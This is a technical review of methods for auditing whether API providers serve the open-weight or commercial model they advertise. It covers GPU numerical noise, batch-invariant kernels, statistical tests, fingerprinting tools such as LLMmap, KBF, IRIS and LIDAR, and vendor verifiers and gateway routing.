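About 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1, and the typical change between GPUs in bfloat16 was 0.063. The share of positions with a margin below a small threshold is roughly proportional to that threshold, so about 0.6% had a margin below 0.063. Half of those would flip, which makes p, the chance of a flip at each position, about 0.003. An answer of 200 tokens would then diverge about 45% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 95% of the time. This calculation is rough, but Cooper and colleagues used the full version and its predictions were fairly close to their measurements, with a median ratio of predicted to measured divergence of 1.5.

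Higher precision therefore reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. If the noise is ten times smaller, there are ten times fewer flips. With 32-bit arithmetic, answers to fewer than 1% of problems diverged between GPUs.

Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text and the two answers diverge. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again under a load of six requests per second. Usually the first few hundred tokens were identical, and some answers matched for all 512. But after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately. An auditor who compares texts will therefore get more matches from short answers than from long ones.

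Fixing the sampling seed doesn't stop answers from varying, because the same random number can select a different token when the probabilities differ slightly. Cai and colleagues also saw this noise in log probabilities, within the first 20 tokens of greedy answers.

### Batch-invariant kernels

It is possible to remove the effect of the batch. A kernel is batch-invariant, in the definition given by *CoRun* (2026), if a request gets the same output whatever other requests are in the batch and wherever it sits among them. If F(x, s, B) is the answer to prompt x with seed s in batch B, and the model and machine stay the same, batch invariance means:

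F(x, s, B) = F(x, s, B′) for all batches B and B′

Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab released kernels of this kind in September 2025. The kernels add in the same order for every batch size and give up optimisations such as split-K. The deterministic mode in the SGLang engine is built on that work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Another widely used engine, vLLM, has a similar mode that is still in beta, according to its documentation page *Batch Invariance*. It runs on recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, and the page lists dozens of compatible models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b. A provider has to turn the mode on, and doing so slows the service.

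Estimates of how much deterministic inference slows a server down vary widely. Cooper and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% for matrix multiplication with He's kernels. Gond and colleagues measured a 63% drop in peak speed for the same operation, and found that a server handling 11 requests lost 56% of its throughput when one of them needed a deterministic answer. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes, although some of the largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers.

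Newer methods add much less delay. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast kernels and fix only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is used. Their system took 4% to 17% longer per token than the standard modes. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch instead and reports 5.4% to 6.9% more latency on two Qwen3 models, while vLLM's own mode more than doubled it. With slowdowns this small, a provider could reasonably offer reproducible answers to customers who want to audit it. But an auditor can't assume that a provider uses any of these methods.

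Even if a provider uses batch-invariant kernels, the auditor's copy may give different text. Batch invariance fixes the order of addition on one set-up, and a different GPU may use a different order or round differently inside its tensor cores. Xin and colleagues guarantee identical output only for the same model, deployment and tuning. Their system gave different text on some problems after they retuned it for another level of load. Keeping the output identical when the model is split over a different number of GPUs requires another set of special kernels, which *CoRun* describes as adding the parts in a fixed tree.

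Cooper and colleagues got nearly identical output from different GPUs by avoiding tensor cores for the model's main matrix multiplications and using standard 32-bit arithmetic in a fixed order. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, only one problem came out differently on the three types of GPU. However, the largest of these models had 8 billion parameters, and each ran on a single GPU. Avoiding tensor cores also gives up much of the speed that providers buy expensive GPUs for, so the method seems more useful for checking answers than for serving customers.

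### Settings that look like a different model

The choice of inference engine can affect answers much more than rounding does. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested the same weights on the same type of GPU with five engines and a reference implementation, using greedy decoding and one request at a time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.47% on GSM8K with the reference implementation and 61.87% with Ollama, an engine popular for running models at home. An auditor who saw a drop of 16.6 points at an API might well suspect that the provider had substituted a smaller model.

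Most of this gap came from two of Ollama's defaults. Ollama added an extra token to the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.35 points. It also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. Solutions to mathematics problems have to repeat numbers and symbols, and turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points. After Pape and colleagues aligned the prompts and settings, smaller differences remained, but no engine was consistently better or worse.

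Many commercial providers limit sampling to the most likely tokens, either a fixed number (top-k) or as many as it takes to reach a certain total probability (top-p). This removes unusual words that the model would otherwise sometimes produce. According to *API-TAIL*, the developer of Qwen3.8-27B discourages repetition on its own endpoint with a presence penalty of about 1.5. *API-TAIL* also tested whether the temperature setting worked on 36 endpoints by sending 20 prompts at temperatures 0 and 1 and comparing how the answers began. On six of them, the setting appeared to have no effect.

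Even the date can change a model's answer. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so a reference run on Tuesday may not match an API call from Monday. Cooper and colleagues found that when their tests ran over more than one day, the change of date alone caused up to 37.6% of answers to differ between GPUs.

Differences like these probably contributed to the complete mismatch that Cai and colleagues found between API services and their own copies of two models. They attribute it to GPU noise and to differences in the providers' algorithms. But with noise alone, some of the 100 answers would probably still have matched. In the GPU comparison by Cooper and colleagues, answers to about 15% of problems typically matched on all three GPUs, and at that rate at least one of 100 prompts would almost certainly produce a match. Cai and colleagues did not isolate the cause,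 so their result shows that exact matching is impractical but not how much of the mismatch is numerical.

### The composite null hypothesis

Because of all this, the hypothesis that an endpoint's answers have exactly the same distribution as the reference model's is false for almost every honest provider. A small audit may not notice the difference, but a large enough one will, so collecting more data eventually makes false accusations more likely. The composite null hypothesis avoids this. In the notation used earlier, with C as the set of legitimate configurations, it is:

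H₀: for some configuration c in C, P_actual(y|x) = P_c(y|x) for all x from π

Here P_c is the distribution of the claimed model's answers under configuration c, which can specify the temperature, truncation, penalties, system prompt, engine, hardware and precision. The auditor rejects H₀ only if the answers are implausible under every configuration in the set. A simple way to do this is to find, for each configuration, the score that an honest endpoint would exceed in only 5% of audits, and use the highest of these scores as the threshold:

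τ = max τ_c over all c in C

Suppose an audit counts how many of 200 answers look unusual for the claimed model. With default settings, an honest endpoint gives more than 4 unusual answers in 5% of audits. At a higher temperature, it gives more than 12 in 5% of audits. If both settings are legitimate, the threshold has to be 12 to keep false alarms to 5%. A provider that substitutes another model on one request in ten might produce 10 unusual answers and pass, although it would have failed with a threshold of 4.

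*API-TAIL* measured both sides of this trade-off between false alarms and power. Its test flagged the developer's own Qwen endpoint in 26.9% of short-answer audits when C left out five penalty settings, and in 3.5% when C included them. But C also contained copies of the model with 4-bit weights, and three endpoints that advertised 4-bit weights passed at least 99.7% of these audits. Passing this test is therefore very weak evidence about precision. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest results from two types of GPU, the wider range of acceptable results similarly made it harder to detect that Qwen3-30B-A3B was running at a temperature 0.1 too high.

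No list of configurations can cover every possible system prompt, and some prompts change the answers more than a substitute model would. *API-TAIL* allowed for a default system prompt, but one provider openly adds its own. *API-TAIL* still flagged that provider in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer audits.

Providers could make audits much more effective by publishing their settings. The auditor could then rule out configurations the provider says it doesn't use, which makes substitution easier to detect without raising the risk of falsely accusing an honest provider. Cai and colleagues point out that a low benchmark score could result from a high temperature instead of a substitute model, so a provider that hides its temperature always has an innocent explanation for a low score.

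### Whether 8-bit weights belong in the set

The hardest configuration to classify is an endpoint that serves weights in FP8, an 8-bit format, without stating its precision. Of the 26 endpoints that *API-TAIL* counts as plainly honest, 14 advertised FP8, 4 advertised 16-bit weights and 8 stated no precision.

These numbers are a good reason to include FP8 when the provider doesn't state a precision. It is the most common advertised precision in this sample, so a customer who orders an open-weight model without asking about precision should probably expect it. Some developers, including Qwen, also publish official FP8 copies of their models. The loss of quality is often small. Cai and colleagues measured a drop from 78.17% to 77.84% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, for an FP8 copy of Llama 3 70B. Some engine defaults have a far larger effect.

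But the loss isn't always small. The FP8 copy of Llama 3 8B scored 15.24% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 20.43% for the original. Reducing precision also saves the provider money, and customers can't take that into account when comparing prices unless the provider discloses the reduction. FP8 can make answers less reproducible too. Xin and colleagues note that some versions set the rounding scale from the largest values in the whole batch, so one customer's request can affect how the server rounds another's.

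It seems best to count undisclosed FP8 as legitimate when a provider is accused of serving a different model, and to treat the missing disclosure as a separate, lesser complaint. An auditor can run the test twice, once with only 16-bit configurations in C and once with FP8 added. If the endpoint fails the first test and passes the second, lower precision is a plausible explanation, although the wider set may have made the test too weak to detect some other difference.

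## Identifying a model from its answers to chosen questions

Even an honest provider's answers vary, so an auditor has to identify a model by patterns that vary less, such as which number it tends to give when asked for a random one. A fingerprint is a pattern that distinguishes a model from others, and a probe is a prompt chosen because different models answer it differently. The auditor sends the same probes to the endpoint and to a trusted source of the claimed model, then measures how much the answers differ.

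### Asking the model its name

The simplest probe is to ask "Who are you?" and search the answer for words such as "Llama" or "Meta". Cai and colleagues asked four open-weight models and their FP8 copies questions like this, 500 times each. At best, the answers gave the model's family and developer, which isn't enough to distinguish a large Llama from a small one. Direct questions about the number of parameters or the precision got a correct answer less than 5% of the time, and the models often refused or made something up.

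A model asked for its name can't inspect its own weights to find out. It gives a name from its training data or its system prompt, and either can be wrong. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, probably because so much text on the internet comes from ChatGPT. A wrong name is therefore weak evidence of substitution. When Tian added a system prompt of the kind a reseller might use, every substitute gave the claimed model's name, so getting the expected name is no evidence against substitution. Cai and colleagues told three other models that they were Llama, and most answers agreed, although a few contradicted the prompt.

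### Classifying ordinary text

Models also differ in writing style. An auditor can collect thousands of answers from several models and train a classifier to predict which model wrote each one. Cai and colleagues report that in 2025 Sun and colleagues distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80% accuracy.

The same approach does no better than guessing on quantized copies. Cai and colleagues generated 10,000 training answers and 1,000 test answers from each version of a Llama, a Gemma, a Mistral and a Qwen model. They then trained four kinds of classifier to distinguish each original from its copy in FP8 or INT8, another 8-bit format. The 32 accuracies ranged from 48.70% to 51.65%. Guessing would give 50%, and with 2,000 test answers, luck alone could move a result by about two points in either direction.

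### LLMmap and the nearest known model

LLMmap, the tool behind many of the reseller results, needs only eight answers. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, selected questions that consistently bring out differences between models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) describes what the released program does with the answers:

1. It cuts each answer to 650 characters.
2. A separate language model converts each question and each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the text.
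3. A trained network combines the eight questions and answers into one list of 384 numbers, which is the fingerprint.
4. The program compares this fingerprint, u, with the stored fingerprint, v, of every model in its database, and ranks the models by cosine distance:

distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The model with the smallest distance is the match.

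Some model in the database is always the nearest, even if the true model isn't there. The auditor can set a maximum distance and treat anything beyond it as unknown, but this works badly when the database contains a close relative. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) tested LLMmap, using a database of 16 models, on four others from the same families, with all the questions passing through coding agents. Depending on the agent, LLMmap accepted 90% to 100% of the samples from those four models as one of the 16. This is another reason to doubt that the supposed GPT-5 at two resellers was really GLM-4-9B.

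LLMmap can also name the wrong model even when the right one is in its database. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added 16 commercial models to the database, then tested the same 16 endpoints again. Five matched a different model. This error rate is far higher than the 3% that Zhang and colleagues measured, but the honest endpoints in Zhang's study covered only three models, while the 16 in *KBF* included several close relatives. LLMmap is a cheap way to find endpoints worth investigating, but a mismatch alone is not enough evidence to accuse a provider. Providers can also easily recognise its fixed questions.

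### One-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100, 30 times each. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53, while GPT-4o's answers were spread over 42, 37 and 57.

Bruckner's full set has ten tasks of this kind, such as naming a colour, naming a city or flipping a coin. Each task is written in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 prompts. Bruckner sent them to 165 models through OpenRouter at temperature 1, repeating each prompt 30 times, or 15 times for expensive models. The roughly 326,000 requests cost only $34.44 because the answers are a word long.

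To compare two models on one prompt, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P(a) and Q(a) be the shares of the two models' answers that are a, and let M(a) be the average of P(a) and Q(a). Then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/M(a)]

The sums run over all answers that occur. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

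Suppose the claimed model always answers 42, while the endpoint answers 42 half the time and 37 the other half. The average distribution M is then 75% for 42 and 25% for 37. The calculation is:

First sum: 1 × log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415

Second sum: 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208

JSD = ½ × 0.415 + ½ × 0.208 = 0.311

If the endpoint always answered 47 instead, the divergence would be 1.

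The distance between two models is the average over all the prompts. The median distance was 0.463 between two different models and 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers. The second figure is above zero because small samples always differ a little.

The auditor accepts an endpoint if its distance from the claimed model is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more substitutes but also flags more honest endpoints. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of honest endpoints flagged equals the share of substitutes accepted. Bruckner found an equal error rate of 7.3% with all 40 prompts, 10.6% with eight prompts (about 120 queries) and 23.3% with one prompt.

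These rates are a best case, because the honest comparisons used two halves of one set of answers, collected at the same time from the same mix of providers. An auditor normally compares one provider with another. Bruckner found a median distance of 0.227 between two providers of the same model. The chance that two sets of answers from the same model are closer than two sets from different models fell from 97% to 88% when the reference came from another provider.

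For 10 of 34 pairs of providers offering nominally the same model, the distance was above the 5th percentile of distances between different models. Since 95% of different-model pairs also exceed that threshold, Bruckner overstates the result in writing that these pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI were 0.392 apart, less than the usual distance between two different models. The largest distance, 0.716, was between Llama 3.2 3B from Cloudflare and from Parasail, and is harder to dismiss. Bruckner points out that updated weights, permitted quantization or caching could cause such differences, and does not accuse any provider of fraud.

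The fingerprints also showed an unexpected similarity between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and the open-weight Qwen3-235B. The distance between them was 0.141, about the same as between two halves of one model's answers. This strongly suggests that the models are closely related, though it can't establish what Writer did. A large distance is weaker evidence that two models are unrelated. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models is a documented derivative of Llama 3.3, yet its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model, so heavy further training can erase the original fingerprint.

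Bruckner left out models that always reason before they answer, because their final word does not come directly from the distribution the method measures. This excludes some of the most valuable models to audit, including GPT-6 Astra. Similar questions can still work if the model also reasoned before giving the reference answers. Tian asked for random coin flips, digits and numbers, and detected every substitute for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whose reasoning cannot be switched off. Tian's reference answers came from new conversations, however, and a long conversation can shift the genuine model's answers.

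### Random strings on a planned budget

One coin flip gives the auditor at most one bit of information. A string of 16 flips in a single answer also shows how often the model switches sides and how long its runs are. IRIS, the method presented in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asks for short random strings and computes 179 statistics of this kind from each. A classifier then estimates the probability that the claimed model wrote the string y, and the score is:

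s(y) = −log P(claimed model | y)

A high score means the string is unusual for the claimed model. IRIS averages the scores of m answers and flags the endpoint if the average is higher than the claimed model would normally produce.

Random strings distinguish related models much better than ordinary text does. Among six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, IRIS identified the right one 92.7% of the time from one string of 16 flips and 99.8% of the time from eight strings. With single flips, 48 answers weren't enough to distinguish the models reliably.

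IRIS also estimates how many queries an audit needs before it starts. Here, the error is the chance that a substitute's average score looks more like the claimed model than the claimed model's own average does. It shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of answers:

error(m) ≈ e^(a − I·m)

A small trial on known models, averaging at most four answers at a time, gives estimates of a and I. The number of queries needed for a target error δ is then (a − ln δ)/I, rounded up. If a is 0, I is 0.5 and the target is 1%, the formula gives 4.6/0.5 = 9.2, so the audit needs ten queries. IRIS uses cautious estimates of a and I and plans for the substitute that is hardest to detect. In tests with an average of about nine queries, this method met the target for 87% of model pairs, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number of queries.

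Some pairs of models remain difficult to tell apart. In a separate test of partial substitution among 17 commercial models, 54 of the 272 possible combinations of claimed model and substitute didn't differ enough to qualify, mostly because the two models were closely related.

IRIS can also be too sensitive. It distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same open-weight model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* attributes this to real differences in quantization and kernels. That is plausible, but honest providers also use different kernels, so an auditor who used one provider as the reference for another would risk making many false accusations. When Fang and colleagues tested IRIS on 16 honest endpoints, it flagged four.

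### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues built their own method, KBF, around answers that a model repeats even when its settings change. Most models know common facts, so these don't distinguish between models. If a fact is too obscure, a model gives a different answer each time. KBF uses facts between these extremes, for which a model consistently gives an answer that other models often don't. GPT-5.4, for example, puts the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, an industrial chemical, at 126°C. A wrong answer is just as useful as a correct one if the model gives it every time.

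The claimed model generates the questions, in 15 fields including chemistry, biology and programming. KBF asks each question several times with different settings and keeps the question only if the answers agree. Each field has its own definition of agreement. For example, boiling points must agree within 3°C, and software release dates must agree on the exact year. KBF can also discard questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way.

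Even the claimed model sometimes disagrees with its stored answers, so KBF asks everything once more and counts these disagreements. From the count it calculates p₀, an upper limit on the model's true disagreement rate with 99% confidence. If an endpoint disagrees on k of n questions, KBF flags it when:

P(X ≥ k) < 0.05, where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

GPT-5.4 disagreed with itself on about five (1.6%) of its 317 questions. That makes p₀ about 4%, or 13 disagreements, and KBF would flag an endpoint with 20 or more. A much weaker model would be far above that threshold. GPT-4.1-nano disagreed with each of the six flagship models in the test on at least 72% of their questions.

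KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which one of 16 models replaced another in the same or a higher price class. It flagged none of the 16 endpoints that served the advertised model, and none of 28 in a second round in September 2026. With no false alarms in 44 tests, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6.6%.

Fang and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the temperature and the reference documents supplied with the question, as an honest reseller's product might. Their results for five claimed models were:

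| Method | Honest endpoints flagged | Substitutes missed |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| IRIS | 6 of 30 | 12 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 of 30 | 14 of 60 |

This comparison favours KBF because KBF had already discarded questions whose answers changed with the settings, while the other two methods used references from one fixed set-up. But that screening is also an advantage in an audit, because the auditor doesn't know the provider's settings. Once the questions exist, one audit of GPT-6 Astra costs $0.67. At 11 reseller platforms, KBF flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, and 10 of those 12 were advertised as Claude models.

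KBF needs enough stable facts, but only six were left after screening when Tian tried a reduced version on OLMo 3.1 32B. A system prompt that asked for approximate answers made 20% of Kimi K2's answers differ from its stored ones, so KBF wrongly flagged it. Stored answers also go out of date. Answers from GLM-5's official endpoint differed from the stored ones on 4.2% of questions in March 2026 and 16.5% in September, and an auditor who still used the March answers would have accused honest resellers.

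A better model can be mistaken for a worse one because it can answer the same factual questions. KBF missed 13 of 85 substitutions by a model from a higher price class, and the claimed model was GPT-4.1-nano in 10 of those 13. These cases matter less to customers, although the audit of resellers found some apparent upgrades.

### Tool choices and agents' actions

Many customers now use models as agents, which call tools such as a calendar or an email program. Some services return only the tool call. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's choice of tool as the fingerprint. The model receives a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that could all do the job. The tools are listed in random order with descriptions of similar length, so neither order nor length should affect the choice.

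AgentProv uses 20 such situations and repeats each 50 times, which costs less than $1 per endpoint. Let φ_R(k, a) be the share of all the reference model's responses that came from situation k and chose option a, and let φ_S(k, a) be the same share for the endpoint. The difference between the two is:

T = Σ [φ_R(k, a) − φ_S(k, a)]² over all situations k and options a

To estimate how large T would be by chance, AgentProv mixes the two sets of choices within each situation, divides them randomly into two groups and recalculates T. It does this 1,000 times and flags the endpoint if the original T is larger than 95% of the recalculated values.

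AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 small open-weight models and never flagged a model as different from itself. Two text-based tests also distinguished every pair, so this result alone doesn't show that tool choices work better than text for telling models apart. AgentProv also counts failing to call a tool as a choice, so part of the difference between such small models may be how often they fail to call one.

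AgentProv's advantage over the two text-based tests appeared when models had hidden system prompts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested five models with three different system prompts each, without changing the weights. AgentProv wrongly flagged 1 of the 15 combinations, while the text-based tests wrongly flagged 10 and 8. One of the text-based tests flagged three of the five models when the added prompt was a single space. In a separate scan of 75 OpenRouter endpoints, 44% used a prompt format that differed from the model's official one, so such false alarms would come up often in practice.

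The results on real services are harder to interpret. AgentProv accepted seven of nine OpenRouter endpoints, while the two text-based tests accepted one and two respectively. Token counts suggested that five of the nine endpoints added hidden text, which could explain some of the text-based tests' rejections. But nobody outside the providers knows which models were running, and AgentProv may have missed real differences.

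Coding agents offer more behaviour to observe. A program called a harness gives the model access to files, runs its commands and returns the results. LIDAR, the method in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, has the model do three small programming tasks, each in two versions. One version of the first task asks the model to run the tests, and the other lets it decide whether to run them. In the second task, the tests either run normally or fail once with a temporary error. In the third, a supplied test either matches the written instructions or contradicts them.

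Wang, Xie and colleagues turn the six runs into 272 measurements, such as whether the model ran a test after its last edit and whether it investigated an error before trying again. When they asked for a simple bug fix, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 also reread the edited file before replying, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests. LIDAR compares the measurements with 15 earlier sets from each known model, giving less weight to measurements that normally vary a lot.

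In tests with 24 current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, LIDAR identified the right one 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness. LLMmap managed 45% to 57% through the same harnesses. When the true model could be missing from the database, LIDAR correctly identified known models only 71% to 76% of the time and misidentified 12% to 15% of samples from unknown models as known ones. A customer whose service ran the claimed model would therefore get no confirmation about a quarter of the time. LIDAR also needs separate references for every harness, and Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test agents that use different models for different steps.

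### Why stable fingerprints miss small changes

A fingerprint has to be built from features that don't change when an honest provider uses another GPU or adds a system prompt. But quantization shifts a model's probabilities slightly, much as numerical noise does, so removing the effect of the noise also removes much of the effect of quantization.

KBF discards questions with unstable answers, ignores small numerical differences and allows for more disagreement than it measured. Fang and colleagues tested it on nine providers that served GLM-4.7 or DeepSeek-V3.2 at reduced precision, and it flagged none of them.

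The answers still held some evidence of a difference. Fang and colleagues applied McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where just one of the reference and the provider matched the stored answer. Suppose that 20 questions matched only for the reference and 3 only for the provider. The provider then has 17 more mismatches than the reference. KBF might tolerate that many among several hundred questions, but a split of 20 to 3 is very unlikely to arise by chance. The test found a difference at three of the five GLM-4.7 providers and one of the four DeepSeek providers. It can't show that precision was the cause, because the providers' hardware and software may also have differed from the reference.

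Tian compared two ways of scoring the same answers and found a similar trade-off. A text classifier's score hardly changed with FP8 weights, a different temperature or an added system prompt. A score based on the probability of each answer under the claimed model's own weights flagged a changed temperature in every session. The first score is suited to checking which model is running, and the second to checking its exact configuration. An auditor who suspects reduced precision needs something closer to the second, but also has to know the provider's other settings, since any of them could cause a flag.

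## Comparing benchmark and tool-calling scores across hosts

The most common way to check a host (a provider that runs an open-weight model) is to give the same tasks to several hosts of that model and compare their scores. Unlike a fingerprint, a score measures how well the service does customers' work, which is what they care about. It can also reveal faults that an honest host would want to fix. But many things besides substitution can lower a score, and detecting a substitute nearly as good as the claimed model takes a very large number of questions.

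### Moonshot's vendor verifier

In 2025, Moonshot AI built a check of this kind for its open-weight model Kimi K2, which performed inconsistently across hosts. According to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the verifier is meant to help customers choose a host based on performance as well as cost and speed. It mainly tests tool calls, in which the model names a tool, such as a web search, and supplies its inputs.

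The full test has 4,000 requests, each containing a conversation and a list of tools with a schema for each tool's inputs. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a general-use version with half the requests, includes an example request that lets the model search the web or fetch a page. Moonshot's own API answered that request without doing either, so a faithful host should usually do the same.

The main score compares the host's decisions to call a tool with the official API's. Precision (P) is the share of the host's tool calls that came on requests where the official API also called a tool. Recall (R) is the share of the official API's tool calls that the host matched. The score combines the two:

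F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A second score, schema accuracy, is the share of the host's tool calls that fit the schema. Neither score measures whether the host called the same tool as the official API or whether the call was useful.

Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts of Kimi K2 reached only 61% to 72% similarity to the reference in 2025. Even a faithful host wouldn't reach 100%, because random sampling changes the decision on borderline requests. EvalScope gives 73% as the rough pass mark for the later K2 Thinking model. If the same scale applies to both models, the best of these hosts narrowly failed.

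### A failing score from the right weights

The genuine weights can score much lower than that. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Kimi K2 produced 218 valid tool calls in one run on the vLLM engine, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API. The engine detected only 248 tool calls in total, valid or not, so F1 can't have been higher than about 33%.

The developer who investigated found three faults in the software around the model. vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying to it. Empty messages earlier in the conversation put stray code into the prompt. The parser, which extracts tool calls from the model's text, discarded calls whose identifiers had an unexpected format.

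After Moonshot corrected its prompt template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Precision was 81.96% and recall was 85.24%, for an F1 of 83.57%. More than 300 calls were still invalid, and in some of them the model had called a tool that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's API avoids this by restricting the model's output to the tools on offer. It also rewrites the identifiers of earlier tool calls into the format the model expects. A host that lacks these extra steps can therefore score below the official service even if it has the right weights.

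This case supports using the verifier. The verifier exposed the problem, and the developers of the engine and the model repaired most of it. A fingerprint could have identified the model as Kimi K2, but that would not have helped a customer whose tool calls were failing.

### The current version

Moonshot AI released a broader Kimi Vendor Verifier with Kimi K2.6. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the strange benchmark scores users had reported came from wrong sampling settings. The new verifier therefore checks a host's settings first and runs the benchmarks only if the host passes.

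| Check | What it tests | Moonshot's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Whether the host enforces the rules for temperature, top-p and other settings | Pass required |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | 91.0% |
| MMMU Pro Vision | Processing of varied images | 78.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Long answers, which can reveal cache bugs and damage from quantization | 98.4% |
| Tool calls | F1 and schema accuracy | Serves as the baseline |
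| SWE-Bench | Programming as an agent | Test not released |

The AIME score is an average over 32 attempts. The whole process took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. A host can reasonably do this when it launches a model, but few customers would do it every week.

Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that hosts can test their software before release. It promises a public leaderboard of hosts' results, although the announcement contains only Moonshot's own scores.

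The official API will probably remain the usual reference, because very few customers can run the newest models themselves. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). But Anthropic has accused Moonshot of using Claude to answer some Kimi customers, so an auditor who takes that allegation seriously would want reference scores from running the published weights.

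### Tests by gateways

In October 2025, the gateway OpenRouter started using tool-calling results to choose hosts. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) announced endpoints that sent requests only to hosts with better records. In March 2026, OpenRouter made a similar system the default for requests that include tools. The newer system checks whether the tool calls in customers' traffic are valid JSON (a standard data format), name an available tool and fit the schema.

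Oliva (2026) reports in *Auto Exacto* that OpenRouter, by choosing different hosts for the same models, cut tool-call errors by 88% for GLM-5 and 80% for GLM-4.7, from roughly 8% of requests to nearly 1%. The hosts must therefore have differed a great deal in their tool-call error rates.

OpenRouter also runs two benchmarks on each endpoint of selected models, and publishes the scores on the models' pages. One is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other is Tau2-Bench Airline, in which the model acts as an airline's customer service agent. According to OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto*, an endpoint loses priority if its score over the past 32 days falls below:

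threshold = baseline − 2σ

The baseline is the median score of all the endpoints during roughly the first 21 days of testing, and σ is a measure of spread. This threshold can flag a host that scores much worse than the others. But if most hosts had made the same change to the model, the median would include that change and none of them would stand out. Oliva notes that hosts vary most just after a model's launch, so a baseline from that period could also be too lenient. A score can count even if it comes from only 50 GPQA questions, which gives a standard error of about six points for a model that gets 78% right.

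### Precision labels and default routing

OpenRouter labels endpoints by precision, from 4-bit integers to 32-bit floating point, with "unknown" as another option. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* says requests can go to any available provider by default, so they can reach quantized hosts unless the customer sets a filter. It lists price, speed, rate limits, reliability and whether tool calls are well formed as factors in the default routing, but not precision.

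OpenRouter's earlier default favoured cheap hosts more directly, weighting them by the inverse square of their price. It would try a host that charged $1 about nine times as often as one that charged $3. If hosts of quantized models charged less, they would have received most of the traffic. Infron, another gateway, also has a precision filter that is unset by default, according to its *Inference Provider Routing* documentation.

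*compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing models, warns that some hosts, notably through OpenRouter, may serve models at 8-bit or lower precision without explicitly disclosing it. The site's operators tried to avoid heavily quantized versions but could not always see or control how hosts quantized the models.

A low bit count on a host's label doesn't always mean the host has downgraded the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* describes the model as natively 4-bit, so a host labelled "int4" may be serving exactly what Moonshot released.

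An auditor who tests through a gateway such as OpenRouter should choose a single endpoint and turn off fallbacks, or the score may mix results from several hosts. Naming the company isn't enough, because one company can have several endpoints for the same model. DeepInfra, for example, offers Gemma 4 31B through an FP8 endpoint and a "turbo" endpoint. The auditor should also tell OpenRouter to use only hosts that support every setting in the request. Otherwise the request can go to a host that doesn't support one of them, such as temperature, and ignores it.

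### Whether lower precision lowers scores

The evidence on the effects of quantization is conflicting. Oliva writes that OpenRouter has seen no measurable effect on tool calls from quantization alone, and that faulty parsers are more often the cause of problems. Oliva also cites Florian Brand's analysis of GPQA Diamond, which found nearly identical median scores at hosts with very different precision.

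*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. The six labelled FP8, "turbo" or similar scored 5.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 9 points lower on AIME 2025 than the 13 in the 16-bit group. But 9 points on AIME is fewer than three problems, and a "turbo" endpoint may differ in more than precision. The paper also reports the largest AIME gap between endpoints as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another, so its exact figures need some caution.

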